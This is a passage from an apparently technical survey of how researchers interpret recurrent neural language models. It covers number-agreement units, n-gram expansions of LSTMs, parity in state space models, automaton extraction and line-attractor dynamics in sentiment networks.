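### Singular and masculine as defaults

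Jumelet and colleagues applied contextual decomposition to the English model with the two number units and found that it defaults to the singular. When they kept only the contribution of the gates' biases, the model chose the correct verb in 98.8 per cent of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" and in none of those like "the boys near the car greet".

The default is singular even though the plural forms of the verbs in these tests occurred more than five times as often in the training text, partly because English also uses those forms after "I" and "you" and as infinitives. The biases of the output layer favour plural verbs, as their frequency would suggest. The singular default lies in the gates, and nobody has explained why it arises there during training.

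This default may explain why, on sentences taken from Wikipedia, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. If the model falls back on the singular anyway, losing the singular unit should do little harm unless a plural noun intervenes and pushes the short-range units toward the plural. The lesson Lakretz and colleagues drew was that constructed sentences can reveal a unit that an average over natural text would hide.

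Jumelet and colleagues also tested pronouns, with sentences such as "the father likes the woman, because", after which the model can continue with "he" or "she". They used 500 sentences for each combination of genders and measured how often the model preferred "he". In a second version, they replaced words like "father" with jobs that people stereotypically associate with men or women:

| People in the sentence | Preferred "he", words with a definite gender | Preferred "he", stereotyped jobs |
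|---|---|---|
| Two male | 100% | 100% |
| Male, then female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Female, then male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| Two female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

The model almost always chose "she" when the sentence contained two women, but usually chose "he" when it contained two jobs such as nurse and housekeeper. The stereotype was apparently too weak to overcome the masculine default, which again lay partly in the biases. The output layer's bias was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a difference that by itself makes "he" about five times as likely. "He" occurred nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text, so this default matches word frequency, unlike the other one.

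### Twenty Italian models

The 2019 paper states in a footnote that its key findings also held in models with other random starting weights and settings, but it gives no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) gave figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They took the Italian model released by Gulordava and colleagues, trained 19 more that differed only in their starting weights, and ranked the units in each model by how much ablating each one harmed performance.

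For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing the top two units lowered average accuracy to chance. Removing more lowered it to about 10 per cent, so the models were now choosing the singular verb nearly every time. In 19 of the 20 models, the gates of the most important unit behaved as in the English model, writing a value at the subject and keeping it stable until the verb. Seven of these models used one unit for both singular and plural, storing a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. The rest, like the English model, had units that specialised in one number.

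Grammatical gender gave a similar result. In Italian, the adjective in "the boy next to the woman is short" must match "boy" in gender. Removing three units brought accuracy close to chance when the two nouns differed in gender, though here there was no clear default.

This is far better evidence for a recurring mechanism than there is for the sentiment unit, which has appeared in only a handful of training runs. The evidence covers only one architecture, one kind of training text, and sentences with a simple phrase between the subject and the verb. Lakretz and colleagues lacked the annotated data to look for a counterpart of unit 1150 in the Italian models. They inferred from the models' accuracy that something similar must control the gates, so the evidence for unit 1150 comes mainly from the English study.

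### Two subjects at once

If one or two units hold the subject's number, a second subject should cause trouble whenever the model still needs the first. Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction with four types of Italian sentence, given here in English. Each has two subjects and two verbs, and the results concern the verb that belongs to the second subject:

| Sentence | Order of the pairs | The Italian model's result on the second subject's verb |
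|---|---|---|
| The son says that the boy **loves** | One after the other | Almost no errors |
| The son says that the friend next to the boy **knows** | One after the other | Almost no errors |
| The son that the boy **observes** avoids | One inside the other | Many errors when the subjects differ in number, but better than chance |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers **loves** avoids | One inside the other | Worse than chance when the subjects differ in number |

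In the first two types, the main number unit returned to about zero after "says" and then stored the number of the second subject. This model's near-perfect results rule out the simplest shortcut, applying the first noun's number to every verb, because that would have caused errors whenever the two subjects differed in number.

In the last two types, the number unit still held the first subject's number when the second subject appeared. In the third, the short-range units could help, because "boy" comes directly before its verb. In the fourth, "fathers" separates "girl" from "loves", and the short-range units follow "fathers". For this type, the model usually gave the inner verb, "loves", the number of the first subject, as the first-noun rule would. It did better on the outer verb, "avoids", although that verb is further from its subject.

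The researchers predicted this failure from the small number of long-range units before they ran the test. A successful prediction about new sentences is better evidence for the mechanism than a plot of the sentences that led to its discovery. The mechanism also explains why there was evidence for both rival views of these networks. It gives the grammatically correct answer in most sentences but behaves like a shortcut when it has to keep track of two grammatical numbers at once.

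Sixty-one Italian-speaking students read the same types of sentence, one word at a time, and reported any errors they noticed. Like the model, they missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they stayed only just above chance on the hardest type, and the extra distance between "girl" and "loves" did not significantly increase the effect of a conflicting subject. The tests differed in that the students judged whole sentences, while the model chose between two forms of a verb.

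Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people and the model may differ in degree. People find sentences with three such levels nearly impossible, so perhaps they can keep two numbers where the model can keep one. Training on deeper sentences might extend the model's limit without removing it. In related work with an artificial language, LSTMs trained on up to five levels of nesting failed on sentences with more. The Italian model used its long-range units for the outer clause and its short-range units for the inner one, which works only when the inner subject is close to its verb. A fully recursive procedure would treat both clauses the same way.

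## Finding n-grams in the recurrence itself, from 2022

An LSTM can treat "not good" as negative although "good" is positive. Murdoch and colleagues had measured the size of that effect but had not found the calculation behind it. Sun and Lu looked for it in the update rule in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022). They simplified one step of the network, applied the simplified step repeatedly, and found that the state becomes a sum with one term for every n-gram ending at the current word.

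### Unrolling a simplified step

Write one step of any recurrent network as $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. If the previous state is close to zero, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation:

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

Here $g(x) = f(x, 0)$ is the state the word would produce at the start of a text. Each entry of the matrix $A(x)$ is the rate at which one unit of the new state changes with one unit of the old state. Both $g(x)$ and $A(x)$ depend only on the current word.

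If the simplified rule holds at every step, three words give

$$h_3 = g(x_3) + A(x_3)\,g(x_2) + A(x_3)A(x_2)\,g(x_1)$$

The terms depend on the last word, the last two words and all three words. A text of $t$ words gives $t$ terms, and the one for the n-gram from word $i$ to word $t$ is

$$v_{i:t} = A(x_t)A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,g(x_i)$$

This resembles Murdoch and Szlam's expansion of the cell state, which has one term per word, scaled by the later forget gates. Their expansion is exact, but its gates and the values written to the cell depend on all the earlier words. Each term in Sun and Lu's version depends only on the words of its own n-gram, but the sum is an approximation of the state.

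### "Not good" and "not bad"

For a two-word phrase the state is $g(\text{second}) + A(\text{second})\,g(\text{first})$. The later word supplies the matrix, so the effect of negation in "not good" depends on how "good" transforms what "not" left behind. (Some earlier models of adjectives and nouns did the reverse and applied the first word's matrix to the second word's vector.)

Suppose the state is a single number, with positive values for positive sentiment, and that $g(\text{good}) = 0.5$, $g(\text{bad}) = -0.5$ and $g(\text{not}) = -0.8$. These invented values give:

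| Phrase | $A(\text{good}) = 1.5$ and $A(\text{bad}) = -1.5$ | $A = 1.5$ for every word |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.5 + 1.5 × (−0.8) = −0.7 | 0.5 + 1.5 × (−0.8) = −0.7 |
| not bad | −0.5 + (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 0.7 | −0.5 + 1.5 × (−0.8) = −1.7 |

"Not" reverses the sentiment of both "good" and "bad" when $A$ depends on the word. If $A$ is the same for every word, "not" shifts both scores by the same amount, here −1.2, so "not bad" scores lower than "bad". No single shift can reverse both, because reversing "good" requires a shift below −0.5 and reversing "bad" requires one above 0.5. This argument applies when the classifier computes sentiment from the state with a linear formula, as Sun and Lu's classifiers did.

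### How gates enrich the matrix

In a plain recurrent network, $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$, the matrix is

$$A(x) = \mathrm{diag}\left[\tanh'(Wx)\right]U$$

The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so a word can only shrink the rows of one fixed matrix $U$. With a single unit, $A$ has the same sign for every word, so the symmetric reversal is impossible. A plain network with many units is less constrained, because different words can shrink different rows.

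For an LSTM, Sun and Lu stacked the cell state and the hidden state into one long vector. Leaving out the biases, as they did, the part of the expansion that gives the new cell state is

$$c_t \approx i \odot \tilde{c} + f \odot c_{t-1} + \left(\mathrm{diag}[\tilde{c} \odot i']\,U_i + \mathrm{diag}[i \odot \tilde{c}']\,U_c\right)h_{t-1}$$

where the network computes the gates $i$ and $f$, the candidate $\tilde{c}$ and the slopes $i'$ and $\tilde{c}'$ from the current word alone. The forget gate now gives each word its own rate of forgetting. The term with $U_i$ describes how the previous hidden state opens or closes the input gate, and it contains the word's own candidate, which can be positive or negative. If "not" leaves a state that closes the gate, it therefore pushes the cell state down at "good" and up at "bad". A plain network has no such term.

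The straight-line approximation can exaggerate this effect. An input gate cannot go below zero, so closing it can block the negative value that "bad" writes to a unit but cannot make that value positive. Closing gates can reverse the sign of the total only if "bad" writes to at least two units. If "bad" normally writes −0.9 to one unit and 0.4 to another, for a total of −0.5, closing only the first unit's gate leaves 0.4.

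### Models built only from n-gram terms

To see how much such terms can do, Sun and Lu trained new models that follow the simplified rule exactly, with $g$ and $A$ in the form they take for an LSTM. Another set of models used only the longest n-gram, $v_{1:t}$. The table gives average test results:

| Task | Full LSTM | Sum of all n-gram terms | Longest n-gram only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, accuracy | 84.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
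| IMDB, accuracy | 88.7% | 89.2% | 50.2% |
| News topics, accuracy | 91.5% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| Relations between two nouns, F1 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Names of people, places and organisations, F1 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 46.6 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity (lower is better) | 109.8 | 113.2 | 117.0 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 112.4 | 112.6 | Training failed |

On sentiment, the simplified models tied with the LSTM. They scored at least as high, but accuracy varied between runs by about one point, which on SST is about 18 sentences. Sun and Lu limited the size of the standard networks' recurrent weights in these tests, which may have lowered the LSTM's accuracy slightly.

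The LSTM's clearest advantage was five points, in classifying relations such as cause and effect. In language modelling its advantage was small. Perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct word) rose from 109.8 to 113.2, so the correct word became about 3 per cent less probable on average. Sun and Lu suggest that the higher-order terms they dropped carry some of the missing information.

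The longest n-gram did surprisingly well on SST, considering that only the first word of the sentence enters it as a vector and the others enter as matrices. On IMDB, where reviews ran to 437 words, it did no better than guessing, probably because the long product of matrices shrinks the vector to almost nothing, much as repeated multiplication by a forget gate of 0.95 would. The full sum avoids this problem because it also contains short n-grams from the end of the review.

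### Testing negation on 120 adjectives

Sun and Lu then checked whether the terms behave like the invented example. They automatically selected 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives from the SST vocabulary, such as "enjoyable" and "tedious", and put "not" in front of each. They scored each phrase by multiplying its n-gram vector by the classifier's output weights. For "not good", this vector is $A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$, without the separate term for "good".

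They calculated these scores for the new models and for standard LSTMs and GRUs by working out $g$ and $A$ from the trained weights. In all of these, "not" generally reversed the sign for both groups of adjectives. The simplified model based on a plain recurrent network failed on the negative adjectives. So did a model that uses one fixed matrix for every word, as the example predicts.

Sun and Lu also tested the role of the matrix more directly by keeping the plain network's $g$ but giving it a somewhat richer $A$, in which a word can flip the sign of a row as well as shrink it. This model generally handled phrases like "not bad" better than the plain one, although it was only about one point more accurate on SST.

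The results are plots of score distributions, with no count of how many adjectives reversed. They also cover only "not" directly before an adjective. The models initially did much worse with "very", which Sun and Lu attribute to its lower frequency in the five-grade training data, where it occurs 1,729 times and "not" occurs 4,601 times. When they trained on the average of the states at all positions instead of the last state, "very" generally strengthened an adjective and "not" weakened it.

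### How far the expansion is from the LSTM

The approximation assumes a small previous state, but an LSTM's cell state often isn't small. In the English model with the number units, a unit could hold a value below −1. If a unit holds −1.2, the forget and output gates are fully open, and the current word adds nothing to the cell, the approximation gives a hidden value of −1.2, while the exact value is tanh(−1.2), or about −0.83.

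Sun and Lu measured the error on SST by giving the expansion the LSTM's true previous state and having it predict only the next state. The average error was 46.6 per cent of the true state's length. Training with a stronger penalty on large weights reduced it to 33.3 per cent, against 15.1 per cent for a GRU. These single-step errors can accumulate over a sentence. Sun and Lu concluded that the approximation cannot fully replace a standard network.

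The accuracy of the simplified models therefore shows that a sum of n-gram terms can classify reviews as well as an LSTM does, which is evidence more about the tasks than about the LSTM. Sun and Lu did not report fidelity, which is how often the sum of the terms extracted from a trained LSTM gives the same answer as that LSTM. The negation test on trained LSTMs is more direct evidence of what the original network does, but it covers only two-word phrases, where errors have little chance to build up.

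The expansion also omits part of the mechanism that Lakretz and colleagues found for number agreement. While unit 1150 is active, it keeps the forget gates of the number units open. This effect multiplies unit 1150's value by the stored number. Both are parts of the previous state, and a first-order expansion drops all products of such parts. A model trained on the simplified rule might learn another way to keep the number, but Sun and Lu did not test agreement.

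"N-gram" also means something different here than in a phrase rule. Murdoch and Szlam's rule classifier looked for phrases of at most five words anywhere in the text, while every n-gram in Sun and Lu's sum ends at the last word, and the longest covers the whole text. If "not worth the money" occurs in the middle of a review, no term covers only that phrase. The phrase affects the answer as part of longer n-grams, after the matrices of all the later words have transformed it. The sum explains how a recurrent network can combine words, but a 160-word review gives 160 terms, many too long to read as a phrase.

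### N-grams in state space models

Many newer recurrent networks use exactly the update that only approximates an LSTM. State space models keep a state vector like an LSTM but update it linearly, which lets training process all the words of a text in parallel. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) write the update for a family of such networks, including the language model Mamba, as $H_t = A(x_t)H_{t-1} + B(x_t)$, which is Sun and Lu's rule in different notation. The unrolled sum is therefore exact for a single layer, although in higher layers the "words" are outputs of the layer below and already contain context.

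Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *State space models can express n-gram languages*, proved that even a simpler version can reproduce any n-gram language model as closely as one likes. Their model uses the same matrix for every word:

$$h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t, \qquad y_t = C\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_t + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Unrolling the state gives $h_t = Bx_t + ABx_{t-1} + A^2Bx_{t-2} + \cdots$. If some power $A^n$ is zero, everything older than the last $n$ words drops out, and the model has a fixed window. A state of two numbers shows how this works. Let $A$ copy the first number into the second place and discard the second, and let $B$ put a number for the current word in the first place. The state is then always (current word, previous word), and $A^2 = 0$.

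The rest of the proof shows that the network can memorise what follows each context. With one unit for each context that occurs in the language, almost any choice of the remaining weights in $A$ and $B$ gives every context its own hidden state. The bias and the ReLU can then make these states linearly independent, so some output matrix $C$ gives each context the right next-word probabilities. The only error arises because a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

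This construction can represent "not bad" correctly with a constant $A$ because its output is a nonlinear function of the state. Either a word-dependent matrix or a nonlinear output can therefore handle negation.

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Nandakumar and colleagues trained a model with 145 hidden units on only 40 sentences from an artificial language with 145 three-word contexts. It completed new sentences almost perfectly, and its hidden states after the same three words clustered together. All but one of the eigenvalues of $A$ (the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in particular directions) had magnitudes below 1, so the influence of old words mostly faded gradually instead of ending at a fixed distance. Real text has too many contexts for one unit per context to be practical.

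Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, studied how Mamba handles n-grams that it has to learn from the text in front of it. They trained small models on sequences of 0s and 1s, each with its own random rule for how the last $k$ symbols determine the probability of the next. The best possible prediction comes from counting within the sequence:

$$P(\text{next symbol is } j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta}$$

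where $n$ is how often the current context has occurred, $n_j$ is how often $j$ followed it, and $\beta$ reflects how the rules were drawn. With $\beta = 1$, a context that has occurred 8 times and led to a 1 on 6 of them gives a 1 a probability of 7/10. A Mamba with a single layer learned to match this formula closely.

Mamba combines each input with a few earlier ones in a short fixed window before it updates the state. Bondaschi and colleagues found that this window had to cover at least $k + 1$ symbols, and that the model failed if the window was removed. A version with the window but without the gating and other nonlinear parts worked as well as the full model. In this task, the fixed window recognises the n-gram and the recurrent state stores the counts. An LSTM has no such window and would have to use its state for both.

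Larger models trained on ordinary text also pass through an n-gram stage. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 saved models with n-gram probabilities from the training text. The models included transformers and two modern recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. Every model's predictions first resembled word frequencies and then n-grams of increasing length, much as Karpathy and colleagues saw in a character-level LSTM. After the earliest training steps, a formula using only a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context always accounted for at least half of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

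The agreement across designs suggests that the task of predicting text causes this sequence, more than anything special to recurrence does. But the agreement concerns only outputs, and the recurrent models compared were small, with at most 169 million weights. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports groups of internal values in Mamba that respond to particular phrases, such as "as a result". These groups are mostly in the early layers of small models and the middle layers of larger ones. The evidence is again a correlation between activity and phrases.

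### What no fixed window can decide

Some simple questions can't be answered by checking which short phrases occur, however many phrases one lists. The standard example is parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Take one string with two 1s and another with three, each with five 0s before, between and after the 1s. Both contain the same phrases of up to five symbols, but only the second has an odd number of 1s. A classifier that only checks which five-symbol phrases occur must therefore give both the same label. Longer phrases don't help, because one can lengthen the runs of 0s to match.

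Phrase counts aren't enough for a linear classifier either, because each additional 1 with its five 0s changes the score by the same amount. The label can therefore switch at most once as the string grows.

A single unit of memory solves the problem. Grazzi and colleagues give a solution in the form $h_t = a(x_t)h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$, with $a(1) = -1$, $b(1) = 1$, $a(0) = 1$ and $b(0) = 0$. For the string 1011, starting from a state of 0:

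| Symbol | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 × 1 + 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 × 0 + 1 | 1 |

The state is 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 after an even number, for strings of any length. One could expand this into Sun and Lu's n-gram terms, but the terms would cover the entire string, so they can't replace the explanation that the unit stores one bit.

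Like "not bad" in the invented example, the solution relies on a negative value of $A$ for some inputs. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a network of this linear kind cannot solve parity at every length if its matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues. With one unit, this is because a non-negative $a(1)$ makes the state move steadily in one direction on a string of 1s. With limited numerical precision, the state eventually stops changing, so it is the same for odd and even lengths.

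Mamba's original factors lie between 0 and 1, so the proof applies to it. When Grazzi and colleagues trained Mamba on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 256, it did no better than guessing. Allowing factors down to −1 gave it perfect accuracy. An LSTM's forget gate is also between 0 and 1, but its candidate depends on the previous hidden state, so a unit's new value can be the opposite of its previous one. LSTMs can track parity and other systems with a finite number of states.

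*Mamba-3* (2026) instead uses complex numbers in the update, which can rotate the state as well as shrink it. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports that it reached a scaled accuracy of 100 per cent on parity, against 3.91 per cent for its predecessor. A version whose rotation was the same for every input scored 4.05 per cent, so the update has to depend on the symbol, as it does for negation. This ability seems to matter much less for ordinary text, since Grazzi and colleagues' modified models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, modelled language about as well as the originals.

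### Describing the memory as an automaton

A finite automaton summarizes tasks like parity better than a phrase list does. It has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them at each symbol. Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches between them. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the extraction of automata from recurrent networks to work in 1991 and 1992 by Giles and colleagues, who grouped similar hidden states into clusters and treated each cluster as one state. It also cites a 1996 proof that a network that robustly learns a language recognized by a finite automaton must arrange its hidden states to match that automaton.

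Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019), in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, trained an LSTM with eight cells to predict the next symbol in strings from the Reber grammar, an artificial grammar from psychology that produces strings such as BTXSE. After training, they recorded the eight cell outputs at every step and sorted these vectors into $k$ clusters. Whenever the network moved from one cluster to another, they drew an arrow labelled with the symbol it had just read. They then merged equivalent states.

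With more than 100 clusters, the automata accepted 85 to 100 per cent of valid strings. The published scores cover only valid strings, so an automaton that accepted every string would score 100 per cent. The scores therefore do not establish that the automata captured the grammar, let alone that they reject the same strings as the LSTM.

Clustering also requires choosing the number of clusters in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this by using L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying whether particular strings belong to the language. The trained network's classification of each string serves as the answer. Once the answers are consistent, L* builds a candidate automaton.

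Checking the proposed automaton against the network is the hard part, because there are infinitely many strings. The method starts by treating all hidden states as one group and follows the automaton and the grouped network in parallel. Eventually, two strings reach the same group but different states of the automaton. Some continuation must make the automaton's outputs for the two strings differ, so the method appends it to both and runs them through the network. If the network's outputs don't match the automaton's, L* has a counterexample and revises its proposal. If they match, the group was too coarse, and the method splits it.

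Weiss and colleagues first trained a GRU on each of seven standard test languages, one of which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s. Their method recovered the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds. They then trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced brackets with letters in between, nested up to 11 levels deep. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, because it needs a separate state for each depth. The method therefore produced a series of automata, using each counterexample to extend the next one by one level. Within 400 seconds it reached depth 8 for both networks.

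The resulting automata agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings, a measure of fidelity that Murdoch and Szlam's rule lists lacked. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, agreement was 87 per cent for the GRU and 94 per cent for the LSTM. Clustering with up to 100 clusters did not produce a correct automaton for any depth.

The method also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search for an automaton to describe this network ran out of time, having reached one with 134 states and nearly random accuracy on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton.

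That is a serious obstacle for natural language, where a network handles thousands of words instead of a few dozen symbols, and makes many irregular mistakes. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large and even infinite sets of inputs, which removes the limit on vocabulary but does not simplify a complicated network.

Phrase rules and automata can also describe the same network at different stages of training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a plain recurrent network with 100 units on the parity of all strings of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every string. Such a network has in effect stored a table of complete n-grams, and it fails on longer strings. When the training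 error reached zero, the states began to merge until only a finite set remained, and the network then gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the network's smoothness. If two strings should get the same answer after every continuation and their hidden states are already close, moving one state towards the other can be the quickest way to reduce the error. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every continuation in the data. Merging required enough training strings and small enough starting weights, so a network can fit its training data perfectly and still be at the table stage.

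## Whether single units are the right thing to explain, 2018 to 2026

An LSTM can store grammatical number in one or two units, but it doesn't have to store every property that way. The output layer and the gates each compute weighted sums of the whole hidden state, so they can use a combination of many units as easily as a single one. A property can therefore be stored as a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of units, and someone who inspects the units one at a time may not find it.

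Suppose a network uses two units, A and B, for short reviews of a restaurant's food or service:

| Review | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Praises the service | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Criticises the food | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Criticises the service | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The sum of A and B gives the sentiment of every review. Unit A looks like a food unit, because it is positive for both food reviews and negative for both service reviews. No cut-off on its value sorts more than three of the four reviews correctly by sentiment. Ablating A by setting it to zero leaves only the value of B, which has the right sign for only two reviews. This would show that the sentiment output depends on A, but not that the sum gives the sentiment.

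### Ranking units by importance

The argument for still studying single units is that some matter far more than others. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, tested this on LSTMs for translation and language modelling. They trained three copies of each model on different thirds of the data and ranked every unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another copy. They assumed that important units would reappear when a model was trained again.

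They then set units to zero in the translation models, which had 2,000 units in the part that reads the source sentence. Zeroing the top 50 lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. Several of the top units tracked the position of a word in the sentence.

This is good evidence that importance is very uneven. But the ranking can only find properties that recur as single units. If each copy stored a property along a different mix of units, the units involved might not correlate strongly across copies, and would then rank low.

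A second ranking started from a linguistic property. Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, for example, each word's part of speech, and ranked the units by the size of their weights. The probe's penalty combined absolute and squared weights, so that correlated units could share the weight. These are the probe's accuracies on English parts of speech:

| Units available to the probe | Translation model | Language model |
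|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Top tenth, same probe | 69.8% | 54.2% |
| Bottom tenth, same probe | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| Top tenth, probe retrained | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| Bottom tenth, probe retrained | 80.6% | 62.4% |

The original probe is nearly useless with the lowest-ranked tenth of the translation model's units, but a retrained probe reaches 80.6 per cent with them. The ranking therefore shows which units one probe used, and other units also hold much of the same information, as was the case with the sentiment unit. Giving every word its most frequent part of speech scores 91.6 per cent, so a unit could also rank high because it helps to identify the word.

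The number of units that carry the information depends on the property. A couple of units were enough for the names of months, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen. The ten words that most strongly activated one "month" unit were the names of nine months and the word "presidential".

### Information that the model may not use

Zeroing the units that ranked highest for part of speech harmed translation less than zeroing those that recurred across the three copies. Critics of probes often object that a model may not use the information a probe can read. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, applied this objection to rankings of single units. The objection also applies to LSTMs, but the paper's numbers do not, because its main experiments used multilingual BERT, a transformer with 768 units per layer.

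They compared three ways of ranking units. The first used a linear probe like the one above, and the second used a probe that assumes each unit's values follow a bell curve. The third used no probe and ranked units by how much their average value differed between, say, masculine and feminine words. They tested the rankings on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own best ranking. A good probe can therefore produce a high score even when the ranking is bad.

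Antverg and Belinkov tested which units the model used by changing them and looking at the word the model then produced. Zeroing was uninformative because about 400 units in the second layer could usually be zeroed without any effect. Shifting each unit towards its average for the opposite value of the property worked much better. For Spanish gender in the second layer, shifting 50 units turned 37 per cent of the words into the same word in the other gender and changed another 12 per cent in some other way. Zeroing the same 50 units changed 1 per cent of the words and never produced the other gender.

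The bell-curve probe had given the best ranking for small sets of units when the rankings were tested with another probe, but its ranking was usually the weakest when they were tested on the model's output. For Spanish grammatical number in the last layer, its ranking took 140 units to change the number of 16 per cent of the words, whereas the ranking by averages changed 40 per cent with 80 units.

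That comparison favours the ranking by averages, because the ranking selects units with a large difference in averages and the experiment shifts each unit by a multiple of that difference. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the difference. But shifting and zeroing had different effects, which supports Lu and colleagues' suspicion about the number units that zero is not always a neutral value.

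### A line along which evidence adds up

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied how the whole hidden state changes as a network reads, rather than looking at single units. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and one other gated design on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and SST. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state.

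They then searched for fixed points, which are states that the network leaves almost unchanged when the input is a zero vector, the equivalent of a neutral word. If $F$ is the network's update, these are states $h$ for which $\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$ is nearly zero. In each network they found about 500, which lay close to a single curve that ran in roughly the same direction as the weights of the output layer.

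With only one stable fixed point, the state would drift back to it after every word and lose the evidence. A line of fixed points, called a line attractor, lets the state stay wherever the words have pushed it. The two units from the first example can illustrate this. Suppose that at each word, both units take the average of their two previous values, and the word then adds its own input:

| Word | Added to A | Added to B | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
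|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| food | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| slow | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| service | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Every state in which A equals B is a fixed point. The sum is a running total of the evidence, but unit A's value falls at both "food" and "service", which carry no sentiment.

To measure how long the trained networks keep evidence, Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised them, replacing the update near each fixed point with a straight-line approximation. In this approximation, a word $x$ has the following effect on the state $k$ words later:

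$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \left(\ell_a^\top J x\right)$$

Here $Jx$ is the word's immediate effect on the state. The approximation splits this effect into modes that shrink at different rates. The vector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the effect belongs to mode $a$, $r_a$ is the direction in which that part persists, and $\lambda_a$ is the factor by which it shrinks at every word. The time constant $1/|\ln|\lambda_a||$ is the number of words after which about 37 per cent of that part is left.

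In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps 84 per cent of a word's effect, and a mode with a time constant of 100 words keeps 17 per cent. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the slowest mode, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network was more or less counting positive and negative words. The sentiment unit of 2017 could be a special case in which the slowest mode runs along a single unit.

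The same account fitted nearly every combination of network and dataset, though one plain network trained on Yelp oscillated instead of settling. For a single word, the linearised Yelp LSTM predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent. Sun and Lu's expansion had a much larger error on SST. The datasets differ, but it makes sense that an approximation works better around a nearby fixed point than around a state of zero. Small errors still built up over many words, and the linearised LSTM was a much worse classifier than the original.

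Adding up evidence also ignores word order. On Yelp, a classifier that used only word counts was 93.37 per cent accurate, against 95.05 per cent for the LSTM, so a running total could account for most of the LSTM's accuracy but probably not all of it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that a separate mechanism handled phrases such as "not bad", but they had not found it.

### How "not" and "very" change the next words

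Two of the same researchers found it a year later. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) mainly studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Its accuracy fell by about four points when they shuffled the words of each review. They first trained a network on an artificial language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the sign of the next four. Ordinary words moved this network's state along the line. The two modifiers pushed the state off the line, where the network responded differently to the words that followed, and the state returned to the line once the modifier's effect ended.

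To find the modifiers in real reviews, they took the 10,000 most common words and measured how much each one changed the network's sensitivity to the word after it. Most words changed it very little. Those that changed it substantially included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero", "worst" and "poisoning".

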